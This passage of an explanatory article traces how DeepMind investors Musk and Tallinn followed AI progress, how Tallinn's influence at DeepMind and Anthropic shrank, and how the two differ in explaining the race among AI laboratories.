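Musk wanted to see how fast AI was improving, and he said that owning DeepMind shares had helped. But he probably owned them for less than a year, and knowledge about a fast-moving field soon goes out of date. When he warned Altman and Brockman about DeepMind in December 2018, he linked to a publicly available New York Times article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. He added that DeepMind was doing much more, but did not say what.

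By then, some of his other information about DeepMind was rumour. According to Digitpatrox, Zilis passed on stories from Altman and others that some people close to Hassabis met in a London coffee shop without their phones so they could talk away from him.

Watching DeepMind closely may also have misled Musk about the rest of the field. He could see how good DeepMind's researchers were, but when he dismissed OpenAI's chances in 2018, he did not foresee its success with language models. Someone watching only DeepMind would have had little reason to expect that success. An investor who wanted to know how fast AI was improving needed to watch several laboratories, as Tallinn did.

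### How much influence Tallinn had

Tallinn hoped to displace investors who did not care about AI risk. He could do this at DeepMind only until January 2014, when Google bought out all the shareholders, including those worried about the risk.

Anthropic has stayed independent, but Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that his influence there had shrunk too. As the company grew, its board expanded and each stakeholder had less say. Decisions also came so quickly that they were hard to follow for someone who, like Tallinn, does not live nearby.

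Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Tallinn said he had not, at least not directly. He called the delay the first serious exception to the rule that AI companies do not regulate themselves.

He was more encouraged by what the companies' heads were saying. He told Hsu that Amodei and Hassabis had both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. In 2023 he had complained that people in their position kept such worries private. His long friendship with Hassabis may have contributed to the change, but Hassabis was already warning people about AI in 2012, and by 2026 Hassabis had many other reasons to speak up.

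### Whether the world became safer

Neither man thinks the danger has passed. Musk was still warning about it in court in 2026. Tallinn avoids giving a probability of disaster because he does not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he told Hsu that humanity would be "80% doomed or something" if he stopped working on the problem.

The investors gave very different accounts of what went wrong. Tallinn said that Hassabis had planned to build a comfortable lead over other companies, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. The stop could last no longer than the lead, whether that was two years or three months, because rivals would then catch up. According to Tallinn, the plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because researchers and ideas move between the companies and none of them gets far ahead.

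Between them, the two DeepMind investors who were worried about AI risk helped create all three of these rivals, though Tallinn did not comment on this when he listed them.

Musk feared the lead that Hassabis's plan required, because a company far ahead of everyone else could use its position to rule the world instead of pausing. By that reasoning, helping to found a competitor made the world safer. Tallinn thinks competition is now so fierce that the heads of the laboratories cannot slow down on their own, even if they want to.
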